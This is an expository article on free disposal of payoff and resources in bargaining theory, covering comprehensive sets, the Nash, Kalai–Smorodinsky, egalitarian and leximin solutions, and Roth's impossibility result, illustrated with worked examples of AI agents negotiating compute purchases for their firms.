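# Free disposal of payoff and resources in bargaining between AI agents

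## Bargaining problems and what it means to throw payoff away

Bargaining theory studies how two or more parties will, or should, divide a gain that they can get only by agreeing. An agent has free disposal when it can throw away payoff or resources without any further loss. Many bargaining models assume free disposal through a technical condition on the set of possible outcomes, and economists often call that condition harmless. The definitions are the same whether the parties are people, firms or AI systems.

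Suppose two AI agents, A and B, buy cloud computing for different firms. Each firm is its agent's principal, meaning that the agent bargains on its behalf. If the agents combine their orders, the supplier adds 12 free credits, but the agents must agree on how to split them. Otherwise, each firm orders alone and gets no credits. B's firm values every credit at 1. A's firm values each credit at 3 but can use only 6 before they expire.

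Suppose the agents settle on 6 credits each, worth 18 to A and 6 to B. Suppose A can also delete credits from its own account. If it deleted 4 of its 6, its payoff would drop to 6, the same as B's, and B would gain nothing. It is hard to see why A would ever do this, or why B should care that A can.

### The bargaining problem

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the standard model, which John Nash proposed in 1950. The modeller lists every possible agreement, works out what each is worth to each party, and keeps only the payoffs. This leaves the feasible set S, which contains all payoff combinations the agents can reach by agreement, and the disagreement point d, which gives their payoffs if they don't agree. In the credits example, d is (0, 0), with A's payoff written first. If A takes x credits, the payoffs are (3x, 12 − x)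 for x up to 6. Beyond 6, A's payoff stays at 18 while B's keeps falling.

All agents must consent to a point in S, but any single agent can bring about d by refusing. The model also treats two negotiations with the same S and d as the same problem, even if they differ physically, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. The objection matters for disposal because the payoffs are the same whether A deletes a credit or never receives it.

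Modellers usually let the agents agree on lotteries as well. A and B could toss a coin between two splits, and if each agent values a gamble at its average payoff, the result lies halfway between the two splits' payoff points. Lotteries therefore make S convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of S is also in S. The agents can also toss a coin over whether to make the deal at all. With lotteries, the feasible set for the credits is a four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (0, 12), (18, 6) and (18, 0). At (18, 0), A takes all 12 credits and lets 6 expire.

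Two notions of efficiency apply to such a set, and the difference between them causes much of the trouble with disposal. A point is weakly efficient if no alternative is better for every agent. It is strongly efficient if no alternative is better for one agent and worse for none. Suppose A takes 9 credits, 3 of which expire, and B takes 3, giving payoffs of (18, 3). This point is weakly efficient because A can't get more than 18, so no other agreement makes both agents better off. It is not strongly efficient, because the 3 expired credits could have gone to B without making A worse off.

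### Three solutions

A solution is a rule that picks one point from each bargaining problem. According to Kıbrıs, such a rule can be read either as a prediction of what rational negotiators will agree on or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator would make. Three rules recur in the literature on disposal, and each gives a different answer for the credits.

The Nash solution picks the feasible point with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

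$$N(S,d)=\arg\max_{u\in S,\;u\ge d}\;\prod_i (u_i-d_i)$$

For the credits, the product is 3x(12 − x). It peaks at x = 6, so each agent gets 6 credits and the payoffs are (18, 6).

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that looks at what each agent could hope for. Let a be the list of each agent's highest payoff among the agreements that nobody would refuse. Here a = (18, 12). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best feasible point at which all agents get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

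$$\frac{u_A-d_A}{a_A-d_A}=\frac{u_B-d_B}{a_B-d_B}$$

Setting 3x/18 equal to (12 − x)/12 gives x = 4. The payoffs are (12, 8), two thirds of the maximum for each.

Under the egalitarian solution, which Kalai put forward in 1977, the agents get the best feasible point at which they all gain the same amount:

$$u_A-d_A=u_B-d_B$$

Now 3x has to equal 12 − x, so A gets 3 credits, B gets 9, and the payoffs are (9, 9).

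The three answers differ partly because A's firm has a cap on what it can use, but the rules can give different answers even without a cap. Kıbrıs applies the same rules to a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. In the case where the candidate is more risk-averse, its payoff from a tariff rate t is √t and the Union's is 1 − t. The Nash solution then sets the tariff at one third, while the other two rules set it at about 0.38, where the payoffs are equal.

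Equalizing gains requires a common unit of payoff. Suppose A's payoff is recorded in units three times as large, so that a credit counts as 1 for A too. The Nash split still gives A 6 credits and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split still gives A 4, but the egalitarian split now gives A 6 credits instead of 3. Any argument that an agent should discard payoff to make the gains equal therefore depends on the choice of units, and two AI agents with separately written objectives may have no natural common unit.

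Kıbrıs describes the egalitarian solution in words as the best point with equal gains, and in symbols as the point where the smallest gain is as large as possible. The two versions agree for the credits, but they can differ when the feasible set has holes below its frontier, which free disposal rules out. Here, "egalitarian" without qualification means equal gains.

### Lowering a payoff, discarding a resource, harming the other side

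The terms "burning" and "throwing away" refer to at least three different powers, and an argument about one often does not apply to the others.

In own-payoff disposal, an agent lowers only its own payoff. For example, if A holds 6 credits after the split and deletes 4 of them, the payoffs go from (18, 6) to (6, 6).

Resource disposal means that an agent discards goods, money, compute or options, which may change everyone's possible payoffs. Suppose A can delete 4 of the 12 credits in the common pool before the agents reach an agreement. With 8 credits left, B's maximum payoff falls from 12 to 8, and the Nash solution moves from (18, 6) to (12, 4). An agent might instead discard something that matters only if the talks fail, such as its own offer from a rival supplier. This moves the disagreement point but doesn't change the feasible set.

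Destructive power is the ability to lower another agent's payoff or to shrink the surplus that the agents are dividing. If A can get the supplier to cancel B's credits while A keeps its own, A has destructive power over B. This is not free disposal in the strict sense, because the canceled credits belong to B. Destructive power and resource disposal overlap in one case, when an agent deletes credits from the common pool and so shrinks the surplus. Own-payoff disposal differs from both because it leaves the other agent's position unchanged.

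### Comprehensive sets

The technical condition mentioned at the start represents own-payoff disposal and nothing else. A feasible set S is comprehensive if it contains, with every payoff combination, all combinations that are no higher for anyone:

$$u\in S \ \text{ and }\ v\le u \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v\in S$$

Read literally, this condition lets every agent's payoff fall without limit. A milder version stops at the disagreement point d. A set is d-comprehensive if, whenever it contains u, it also contains every v with d ≤ v ≤ u. Kıbrıs describes this as free disposal of payoff above d. The milder version is usually enough, because no agent would agree to less than it can get by walking away. It also fits the credits example better, because an agent that deletes all its credits is back at zero and could go lower only by destroying something it owned before the talks.

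If a feasible set lacks the property, a modeller can add the missing points to form its comprehensive hull, the smallest comprehensive set that contains it. Salamanca Lugo's *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions* illustrates this with a two-agent diagram, which can be reproduced with the credits example. Suppose the supplier no longer lets the agents choose a split, but offers 6 credits to each, and the agents can only choose the probability of accepting. With A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the feasible set is a line from (0, 0) to (18, 6). The hull also includes everything below and to the left of the line's upper end. Where both agents get at least their disagreement payoffs, the hull is a rectangle 18 wide and 6 high, but the full hull extends without limit to the left and downwards.

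The end point (18, 6) is still the only strongly efficient point, but every point on the rectangle's top and right-hand edges is weakly efficient. A can reach one of these, the equal-gain point (6, 6), by deleting 4 credits. Without disposal, no efficient point gives equal gains, because the agents gain equally on the original line only at (0, 0).

A set can be comprehensive even if nobody can delete anything. The original problem, in which the agents choose the split, is already d-comprehensive. A and B can reach (6, 6) there by giving all the credits to A with probability one third, giving them all to B with probability one half, and calling the deal off otherwise. Lotteries make such lower payoffs reachable, as deletion does in the take-it-or-leave-it case. The set also doesn't show who lowers whose payoff. A point with less for B is in the rectangle because the agents could agree that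 B will discard something, not because A could impose the loss. If A can harm B when talks fail, the disagreement point should reflect that.

### When disposable goods give a comprehensive set

In practice, agents can throw away goods, not payoff. According to Salamanca Lugo, the feasible set of payoffs is comprehensive if goods are freely disposable and preferences are monotone, meaning that an agent is never worse off with more. Suppose the agents have reached payoffs (u_A, u_B), and another combination has the same payoff for B but a lower one for A. A can reach that combination by discarding goods until its own payoff falls to the lower level. B's payoff stays the same because B's bundle has not changed.

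The argument depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss. A must be able to discard goods in small enough amounts to stop at the right level, or to discard them with a probability it chooses. Discarding must not reduce A's payoff by more than the value of the discarded goods, and it must not affect B. The agents must also have full information about each other, because with private information they may be unable to discard payoff even when they can discard every good.

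Disposal is not always free. Large power plants are expensive to stop and restart, so when demand drops, their operators sometimes pay customers to take electricity, and the market price goes below zero. Suppose A and B had contracted jointly for a block of such power instead of credits, and A left part of its share untaken. If A pays a fee to have someone else absorb that power, it still lowers its own payoff, but it would need a lottery to lower it by less than the fee. If the contract passes the unwanted power on to B, A's decision also costs B money, so A can no longer reduce its own payoff and leave B's unchanged by discarding power. A could throw away cash instead, if its principal has given it cash it is free to waste.

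Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat training one prediction model for several groups of people as a bargaining problem among the groups. A group's payoff is the negative of the model's expected error on that group, and the disagreement point is a trivial baseline predictor. The feasible sets are typically not comprehensive, because "risk cannot be voluntarily increased". The reason is presumably that all groups share one model, and the permitted class may contain no model that is worse for one group and exactly as good for the rest.

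### Is the assumption harmless?

The usual defence of free disposal is that a rational agent prefers more payoff to less, so it never uses an option whose only effect is to leave it with less. Giving it the option adds points to the feasible set, but some original point beats each added one, and the strongly efficient points do not change. Salamanca Lugo reports that game theorists working with complete information usually treat the assumption as "innocuous", and gives two reasons. First, if payoffs are in money, agents who can agree on one combination of payoffs can also agree on any lower one by promising to burn the difference afterwards. Second, if payoffs do not reduce to money, a modeller should not exclude a combination in advance unless it is certain that the agents will not choose it. If they never choose it, that should follow from their rationality rather than from the modeller's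 decision to exclude it.

The defence is correct for some solutions. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, observes that a problem and its comprehensive hull have the same Nash outcome. Lowering an agent's gain can only lower the product of gains, so none of the added points can maximize it. The argument requires restricting the comparison to points at or above d, since two large losses also have a large positive product. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that all agreements give positive payoffs and by taking the hull within the positive range only. Thomson adds that the equality fails for a variant of the Nash definition that Li proposed in 2021, so the result depends on the exact definition used.

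Han and colleagues prove something similar for their prediction models. Their rule, a refinement of Kalai–Smorodinsky, first maximizes the smallest fraction of possible improvement, then the second smallest, and so on. They add the missing points down to the baseline and show that the rule still picks the same point, as long as the baseline predictor is one of the permitted models. This holds because the rule always picks a strongly efficient point, and none of the added points are strongly efficient.

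The defence is also weakest there. The hull in the take-it-or-leave-it example gained two edges of weakly efficient points, and a rule that requires only weak efficiency can select one of those points. The egalitarian solution selects (6, 6). Kıbrıs notes that this rule is strongly efficient only on problems without such edges, which he calls strictly d-comprehensive. An arbitrator committed to equal gains would then tell A to delete 4 credits that two negotiators left to themselves would probably keep. So whether the assumption is harmless may depend on which of Kıbrıs's two readings of a solution one uses.

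The standard reply to the defence is that free disposal gives a player more threats, because the player can now eliminate part of the proceeds of cooperation. Salamanca Lugo gives this reply to the question of why a rational player would ever agree to harm itself. An option can affect a bargain even if no one uses it. For example, a firm that could close a plant may get a better wage agreement without closing it.

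The reply is incomplete as an argument about own-payoff disposal. If A threatens to delete its own 6 credits unless B gives it a seventh, B can let A go ahead, since B's firm loses nothing. The phrase "proceeds of cooperation" suggests something that belongs to both agents, and a threat to delete credits from the common pool would hurt B. A threat against A's own payoff can work only if B's share depends on that payoff. An equal-gains rule creates such a dependence, and so might a later round of bargaining or a third agent whose deal is tied to A's.

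B also has to believe the threat. Deleting credits leaves A worse off too, so once B has refused, A would do better to keep them. A therefore needs commitment, a binding promise or threat made before the action it concerns. Whether A can commit depends on the order of moves and on what A can bind itself to do, and the pair (S, d) specifies neither.

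## Three agents and a payoff that must be discarded to reach equality

When an arbitrator insists on equal gains, disposal can change the outcome even if nobody makes a threat. With three agents, whether they get anything can depend on it.

Suppose agents A and B act for two firms that want the same one-hour block on a computing cluster, and agent C acts for the cluster's owner. The block is worth 1, net of a fixed fee, to whichever firm gets it. The fee is worth 1 to the owner, whichever firm pays it, and C can't pass any of it back. All three agents must agree, they can use lotteries, and they all get 0 if the talks fail.

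With payoffs in the order A, B, C, the feasible set S consists of all mixtures of (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If A gets the block with probability α and B gets it with probability β, the payoffs are

$$(\alpha,\ \beta,\ \alpha+\beta),\qquad \alpha,\beta\ge 0,\quad \alpha+\beta\le 1$$

C's payoff is always the sum of the other two, so the three payoffs can be equal only if they are all zero. The egalitarian solution is therefore (0, 0, 0). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same, because it gives each agent an equal fraction of their highest possible payoff, which is 1 for all three. All three agents would prefer to toss a coin for the block, so this outcome is not even weakly efficient. Some definitions, including Salamanca Lugo's, rule it out by requiring weak efficiency as well as equal gains, which leaves the problem with no egalitarian solution.

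The Nash solution maximizes αβ(α + β). The maximum is at α = β = 1/2, where A and B toss a coin for the block and the payoffs are (1/2, 1/2, 1).

Suppose C can discard part of its fee. The comprehensive hull then contains (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which the agents reach by tossing the coin and having C discard half its fee. No higher equal payoff is possible, since A and B have at most 1 between them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both move from (0, 0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The Nash solution stays at (1/2, 1/2, 1), which gives A and B the same payoffs and C a higher one.

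Under an equality rule, C gains from being able to burn its own payoff, since it gets 1/2 with that ability and 0 without it. As with A's credits, this holds only if someone enforces the rule, because A and B get nothing from the burning.

A change of units would also remove the waste under the egalitarian rule. If the arbitrator counted C's payoff at half its recorded value, (1/2, 1/2, 1) would give all three agents equal gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not depend on units, so it would still require discarding payoff.

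### Why the hull leaves the Nash solution alone

When every agent's gain is positive, discarding payoff lowers the product of gains, so the hull adds no new maximizers. If some agent gains nothing, the product is zero and stays zero when another agent discards payoff. These points can't be the Nash solution either if at least one agreement gives every agent a positive gain, because the maximum product is then positive.

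This argument works for any number of agents and for non-convex sets. It also covers other rules that maximize a quantity, such as the sum of payoffs, that rises whenever one agent gains and nobody loses.

### Two agents are safe under Kalai–Smorodinsky, three are not

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs a different argument because it equalizes the agents' gains as fractions of their maximum possible gains, instead of maximizing an objective. With two agents and a convex set, the hull still doesn't change the solution.

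Rescale the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each agent's highest possible payoff is 1. Let (t, t) be the highest equal point in the hull. S must contain some u that gives both agents at least t. If u is (t, t), S already contains the solution. Otherwise u gives the agents unequal payoffs, because t is the highest equal payoff, so suppose u gives agent 1 more than agent 2.

S also contains a point where agent 2 gets its maximum of 1 and agent 1 gets no more than 1. Because S is convex, it contains the line segment from u to this point. Agent 1 has more at the start of the segment and agent 2 has at least as much at the end, so the segment passes through some point (s, s). Agent 2 gets at least t at both ends, and therefore at every point between them, so s is at least t. But t is the highest equal payoff in the hull, so s equals t and S contains (t, t). If u favours agent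 2, the same argument works with the agents swapped.

The crossing step fails with three agents because a line in three dimensions can pass the equal-payoff line without meeting it, whereas in a plane a line that goes from one side to the other has to meet it. In the cluster problem, the efficient agreements run from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1). Halfway along, they pass through (1/2, 1/2, 1), which is directly above the equal-payoff point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

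The egalitarian rule lacks this protection even with two agents, because the point where agent 2 does best may still give agent 1 more. This happened with the take-it-or-leave-it offer of 6 credits each, where every agreement lay on one line. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution there is (18, 6) with or without disposal. Salamanca Lugo shows that on such a line an arbitrator can equalize weighted gains for only one ratio of weights unless someone discards payoff. In the credits example, that ratio counts each unit of B's payoff three times as much as a unit of A's. With those weights, the end of the line gives equal weighted gains and the largest weighted sum, and it is also the Nash solution.

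### Roth's impossibility result

The payoffs in the cluster problem, but not the story, come from Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979). Kalai and Smorodinsky had shown that with two agents, only their rule is strongly efficient, symmetric, independent of units and monotonic. Roth asked whether any rule could have all four properties with more than two agents.

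The monotonicity condition in Roth's theorem is weak. If new agreements become possible and no agent's highest possible payoff changes, no agent should end up with less. Roth proved that with three or more agents, no rule satisfies this condition together with strong efficiency and symmetry.

The proof compares the cluster problem, S, with a second problem, T. In S, every strongly efficient agreement uses the block for certain, so C gets exactly 1. T contains all payoffs that are between 0 and 1 for each agent and add up to at most 2. S becomes T if, for example, the agents can make side payments that leave nobody with more than 1. T is symmetric between the three agents, so a symmetric and strongly efficient rule must give each of them 2/3. Every agreement in S is still available in T, and each agent's highest possible payoff is still 1, but C's payoff has dropped from 1 to 2/3, which the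 monotonicity condition forbids.

Free disposal does not remove this contradiction. T is already comprehensive, and the hull of S has the same strongly efficient points as S, all of which give C a payoff of 1. Roth remarks in a footnote that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would be weakly efficient if the theory considered only games with "disposable utility"; but this restriction would not make the rule strongly efficient.

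The waste also explains how the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule stays monotonic. It gives C only 1/2 on the hull of S, so C's payoff rises to 2/3 when side payments become possible. A strongly efficient rule gives C the full fee at the start and then has to reduce C's payoff.

### Maximizing the smallest gain instead of equalizing gains

Another approach keeps strong efficiency and weakens the monotonicity condition. In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) characterized a rule that maximizes the smallest fraction of possible gain, then the second smallest, and so on. Han and colleagues apply a rule of this kind to prediction models. Imai's rule is efficient, symmetric and independent of units, but the characterization requires monotonicity only "on comparable domains".

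In the cluster problem, the smallest payoff is the lesser of α and β, which can't exceed 1/2. Only (1/2, 1/2, 1) reaches 1/2, so Imai's rule selects it without any disposal. On the hull, maximizing the smallest payoff leaves every point (1/2, 1/2, c) with c from 1/2 to 1. The last step of the rule then sets c to 1, which gives the same outcome.

The same holds in general, because the rule always selects a strongly efficient point and the hull adds no such points. Agents can follow an instruction to maximize the smallest gain and then the next smallest on any closed and bounded set, but they can follow one to equalize gains only if the set contains a suitable point with equal gains.

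The verbal and symbolic versions of the egalitarian rule in Kıbrıs therefore give different results in the cluster problem, as do those of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. On S, the formula gives (1/2, 1/2, 1), while the verbal rule gives (0, 0, 0). On the hull, all the points (1/2, 1/2, c) tie under the formula, so a program that only solved the formula could return the wasteful point, the efficient one or anything between them.

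The collapse to zero in Roth's example is an extreme case. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, consider three agents who can mix six outcomes: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Imai's rule selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The sixth outcome is in effect a disposal option, since it is the fifth with 0.1 removed from the third agent's payoff. Without it, the agents could still reach equality by mixing the fifth outcome with small chances of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each would then get about 0.583, so removing the disposal option lowers each agent's payoff by less than 0.02. In the cluster problem, the agents lose their entire payoff because no agreement favours A or B at C's expense.

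Imai's rule also has a drawback. It gives C a payoff of 1 in the cluster problem but 2/3 in T, so C would do better if side payments stayed impossible. An agent in C's position might try to block new options, even ones that could make the other two agents better off.

Whether agents would reach Imai's outcome without an arbitrator is also less clear. Goel and Krishnaswamy design a bargaining procedure for agents who know each other's preferences, in which Imai's outcome is the only result if every agent plays optimally at every stage. The procedure requires each agent's favourite outcomes to leave all the others with nothing. They note that free disposal of payoff, together with a strictly curved frontier, would guarantee this. The cluster problem doesn't meet this requirement, because A's favourite agreement gives C its full payoff, and Goel and Krishnaswamy leave such cases open. Imai's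 rule does not need free disposal, but their procedure for implementing it relies on a condition that theorists often derive from free disposal.

*A characterization of the leximin solution of the bargaining problem* (1999) shows that only Imai's type of rule satisfies Pareto optimality, a "comprehensive hull axiom" and a monotonicity condition. The hull axiom presumably requires a rule to give the same outcome for a problem and its comprehensive hull. The Nash solution would also satisfy this axiom, so the two rules must differ on the monotonicity condition.

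### When smaller groups can make their own deals

In the cluster problem, nothing happens unless all three agents agree. Salamanca Lugo also studies games in which any two players can make a deal without the third. To find the egalitarian solution for these games, one first works out what each pair would get on its own, then looks for an outcome in which any two players gain equally from each other's participation.

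In Salamanca Lugo's first three-player example, players 1 and 2 can make a deal worth 2 to each. Players 2 and 3 can make a deal worth 1 to each, and players 1 and 3 have nothing to offer each other. Player 2 can take part in only one deal, so the feasible payoffs are mixtures of (0, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the payoffs when all three players take part. Without player 3, player 1 would get 2, and without player 1, player 3 would get 1. Their gains from each other are equal if

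$$u_1-2=u_3-1$$

Without player 1, player 2 would get 1, and without player 2, player 1 would get 0. This gives a condition for players 1 and 2:

$$u_2-1=u_1$$

Only the deal between players 2 and 3 gives player 2 more than player 1, so the condition for players 1 and 2 can hold only if that deal is made for certain. But then player 1 gets 0 and player 3 gets 1, although player 1 was supposed to get one unit more than player 3. So no egalitarian solution exists.

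Salamanca Lugo then adds one option, in which players 1 and 2 make their deal and player 1 discards 1 of its 2 units. The resulting payoffs, (1, 2, 0), satisfy both conditions, so the game has an egalitarian solution again.

This outcome is hard to believe as a prediction. Players 1 and 2 can make their deal without player 3, which would give player 1 twice as much and player 2 the same. Player 1 would have to accept a loss just because player 3 loses its chance of a deal with player 2. An arbitrator might order that, but player 1 would have good reason not to go to the arbitrator.

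The other three-player example concerns the Harsanyi value, which John Harsanyi proposed in 1963 to extend the Nash solution to games of this kind. It looks for weights under which players gain equally from each other's participation and the outcome has the largest weighted sum of payoffs. The way players' payoffs are compared is therefore not fixed in advance.

Each pair has one possible deal. The deal between players 1 and 2 pays (1/3, 2/3, 0), the deal between 1 and 3 pays (1/3, 0, 2/3), and the deal between 2 and 3 pays (0, 1/2, 1/2). Only one deal can happen, but the players can choose it by lottery. Without disposal, each pair faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as A and B did, so their weighted gains can be equal only if player 1's payoff counts double. The only balanced outcome is then (8/30, 11/30, 11/30), which requires players 2 and 3 to make their deal with probability 1/5. But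 that deal has a lower weighted sum than the other two. The balanced outcome has a weighted sum of 19/15, and the players could reach 4/3 by never using the deal between 2 and 3. No weights give an outcome that both equalizes the weighted gains and maximizes the weighted sum, so the game has no Harsanyi value.

If player 2 or player 3 can discard its 2/3 after a deal with player 1, it can lower its average payoff to 1/3, the same as player 1's, by doing so with probability 1/2. Equal weights then work for every pair. The balanced outcome for all three players is (4/18, 7/18, 7/18), reached when each deal happens with probability 1/3. These payoffs add up to 1, the largest possible total, so this outcome is a Harsanyi value.

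Nobody discards anything in that final agreement. Disposal matters only for the deals that pairs would make if the third player were absent, and those hypothetical deals determine what counts as a balanced outcome for all three. This example supports the assumption much better than player 1's discarded unit in the other game, because the option to discard affects the result without wasting any payoff. But it still depends on the players accepting hypothetical deals in which one of them discards half of its gain on average. In the supplement to *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, Salamanca Lugo describes free disposal as guaranteeing a "minimal transferability" of payoffs. The phrase fits because a player who can't give payoff to others can at least reduce its own. Real transfers would do more. In Roth's problem T, for example, side payments raise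 the equal payoff from 1/2 to 2/3 and waste nothing.

### Problems without lotteries

So far, the agents could always mix agreements by lottery, but many bargains don't allow this. A firm might refuse to let its agent gamble, or a negotiation platform might offer only a short list of contracts. The feasible set may then be a few points, or a region whose frontier bends inward in places. Theorists who drop convexity have to decide whether to keep comprehensiveness.

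John Conley and Simon Wilkie extended the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules to non-convex problems in a 1991 paper. *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys later results for comprehensive sets that may be non-convex. Lotteries can't help here, but free disposal ensures that each equality rule gives one weakly efficient answer. If t is the highest equal payoff in a comprehensive set, no agreement can give every agent more than t. If one did, the agents could discard down to the smallest of those payoffs and reach a better equal outcome. The Nash solution may give several answers, because a non-convex frontier can have more than one point with the largest Nash product.

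Comprehensiveness ensures that the equality rule has an answer, but that answer may discard almost all of the available payoff. We can add numbers to an example from *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024). Two agents can each get anything from 0 to 1, but at least one of them must get no more than 0.1. The set of possible payoffs is symmetric and comprehensive, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (0.1, 0.1), even though either agent could get 1 without reducing the other's payoff. The Nash solution consists of (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and if the agents could toss a coin between these, each would expect 0.55.

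Xu and Yoshihara note that the usual egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules may give no answer on a finite set. Peitler allows sets that are neither convex nor comprehensive, and gives the example of two agents who can choose only (0, 0), (1, 0.9) or (0.9, 1). If symmetry means equal payoffs, they must choose (0, 0), although both agents would do far better with either of the other outcomes. The table compares what happens if the agents can use either disposal or lotteries. The relative utilitarian rule, which Peitler favours, maximizes the sum of payoffs after scaling each agent's highest possible payoff to 1.

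| Rule | The three outcomes only | Disposal added | Lotteries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | (0.95, 0.95) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian | (0, 0), or no solution | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.95, 0.95) |
| Imai's rule | (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | (0.95, 0.95) |
| Relative utilitarian | (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) | Both, and every mixture of them |

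Without convexity, disposal can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome even with two agents, because the proof that it has no effect in that case relied on convexity. Lotteries are the better remedy here because they give each agent 0.95, while disposal gives each 0.9.

Rules that do without both can satisfy only a weaker form of symmetry. Xu and Yoshihara split Nash's original symmetry axiom into two requirements. The first is that a symmetric problem must have an equal outcome. The second, which is weaker, is that a rule that selects an outcome must also select the version with the agents' positions swapped. Selecting both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) satisfies the second requirement, but someone still has to choose between them. Nagahisa and Tanaka (2000), in *ナッシュ交渉問題におけるImai解の公理化*, a Japanese paper on Imai's rule, treat this as uncertainty for the agents about which selected outcome they will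 get. They assume that each agent judges a set of selected outcomes by the worst one for that agent, and they add an axiom that reflects this caution.

Peitler rejects the idea that a fair arbitrator must prefer a coin toss. An arbitrator who follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, so the lottery can't be better than the best of them. Peitler therefore requires that any outcome a rule selects when lotteries are impossible also be among those it selects when lotteries are possible. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both violate this condition. Only the relative utilitarian rule satisfies it together with efficiency, independence of units, the weaker symmetry requirement and two further axioms.

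This rule never selects an agreement that discards payoff, but it does little to protect an agent who loses out. In the cluster problem, it selects every agreement that uses the block with certainty, including (1, 0, 1), where B gets nothing. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak support for using the rule to divide a surplus, because commercial disputes are often about who is in the right.

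*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* keeps comprehensiveness and allows a rule to leave some outcomes unranked. A move from one outcome to another counts as an improvement only if the list of log ratios between the new and old payoffs belongs to a chosen "improving set". In the cluster problem, the move from the wasteful point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/2, 1) has log ratios of (0, 0, log 2). Under the ordinary Nash solution, any list with a positive sum counts as an improvement, so the wasteful point is not selected. At the other extreme, only moves that benefit every agent count, and the rule selects all weakly efficient outcomes, including both of these points. If an arbitrator then chooses the most equal of the selected outcomes, C has to discard half its fee.

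## Discarding resources or options before the bargaining starts

An agent can also discard a resource or an option before bargaining starts, which changes the feasible set. Under some bargaining rules, the agent gets a higher payoff by doing this, even if it makes no threats.

### Fewer options, higher payoff

Suppose A and B act for two firms that want to build a shared data service. They can choose one of four designs or agree on a lottery over them, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Two of the designs give payoffs to A and B of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The third, full integration, gives (1, 0.7) but requires a software licence that B's firm holds and uses for nothing else. The fourth is simpler, gives (0.75, 0.75) and needs no licence.

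While the licence lasts, the simpler design adds nothing to the feasible set. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of full integration and a 1/4 chance of B's favourite design gives (0.75, 0.775), which is better for B and no worse for A than the simpler design's (0.75, 0.75). The feasible set therefore consists of all mixtures of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). If B lets the licence lapse before the talks, (0.75, 0.75) replaces (1, 0.7) in that list. Kalai and Smorodinsky used these two sets, without the licence story, to criticize the Nash solution.

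On the larger set, B's payoff along the efficient frontier is 1 − 0.3u_A. The product u_A(1 − 0.3u_A) rises until u_A reaches its maximum of 1, so the Nash solution is (1, 0.7). On the smaller set, it is (0.75, 0.75). B therefore gains 0.05 by letting the licence lapse, and A loses 0.25. The lapse helps B because it removes (1, 0.7) from the feasible set. The option to lower its own payoff would not have helped B, because that option only adds points to the feasible set and leaves the Nash solution unchanged.

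Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that B has a stronger position in the larger set, because whatever payoff A demands, B can get at least as much as in the smaller set, and often more. Their monotonicity axiom requires that B then end up with at least as much. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies this axiom. Each agent's highest possible payoff is 1 in both sets, so the rule equalizes the payoffs. B gets 1/1.3, or about 0.77, with the licence and 0.75 without it, so B would renew the licence under this rule.

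The axiom only compares sets with the same highest possible payoff for A, so B may still gain by lowering that payoff. Suppose the agents are dividing a surplus of 1, and B shuts down a delivery channel so that A can take at most half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3), because A's highest possible payoff is now half of B's. The Nash solution stays at (1/2, 1/2), but it can reward B for disposal that leaves A's highest possible payoff unchanged, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not.

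Neither kind of discarding helps an agent under the egalitarian rule, because removing agreements can't create a higher point with equal gains. But an arbitrator who adopts the rule for this reason also has to accept that it depends on a common unit for measuring gains and sometimes requires waste.

An agent that discards an outside option usually lowers its own payoff. If A has a rival offer worth 0.2 and the agents are splitting 1, all three rules give A 0.6 and the other agent 0.4. If A turns the offer down before the talks, it gets only 0.5.

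### Destroying goods before a market opens

A trader in a market can also gain by disposing of goods. In 1974, David Gale published an example in which the trader gives goods away, and Aumann and Peleg (1974), in *A note on Gale's example*, showed that a trader can gain even by destroying them. In their market, A owns 20 units of good x and B owns 10 units of good y. The two traders have the same preferences, and both take prices as given. If A keeps all of its x until the market opens, it ends up with 4 units of x and 2 of y, but if it destroys half of its x beforehand, it ends up with 5 units of each good.

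The result follows from the price of x, which rises eightfold when A discards half its stock. With 20 units of x on the market, one unit trades for only 1/8 of a unit of y, so A's whole stock is worth 2.5 units of y. With 10 units on the market, x and y trade one for one, so A's remaining stock is worth 10 units of y.

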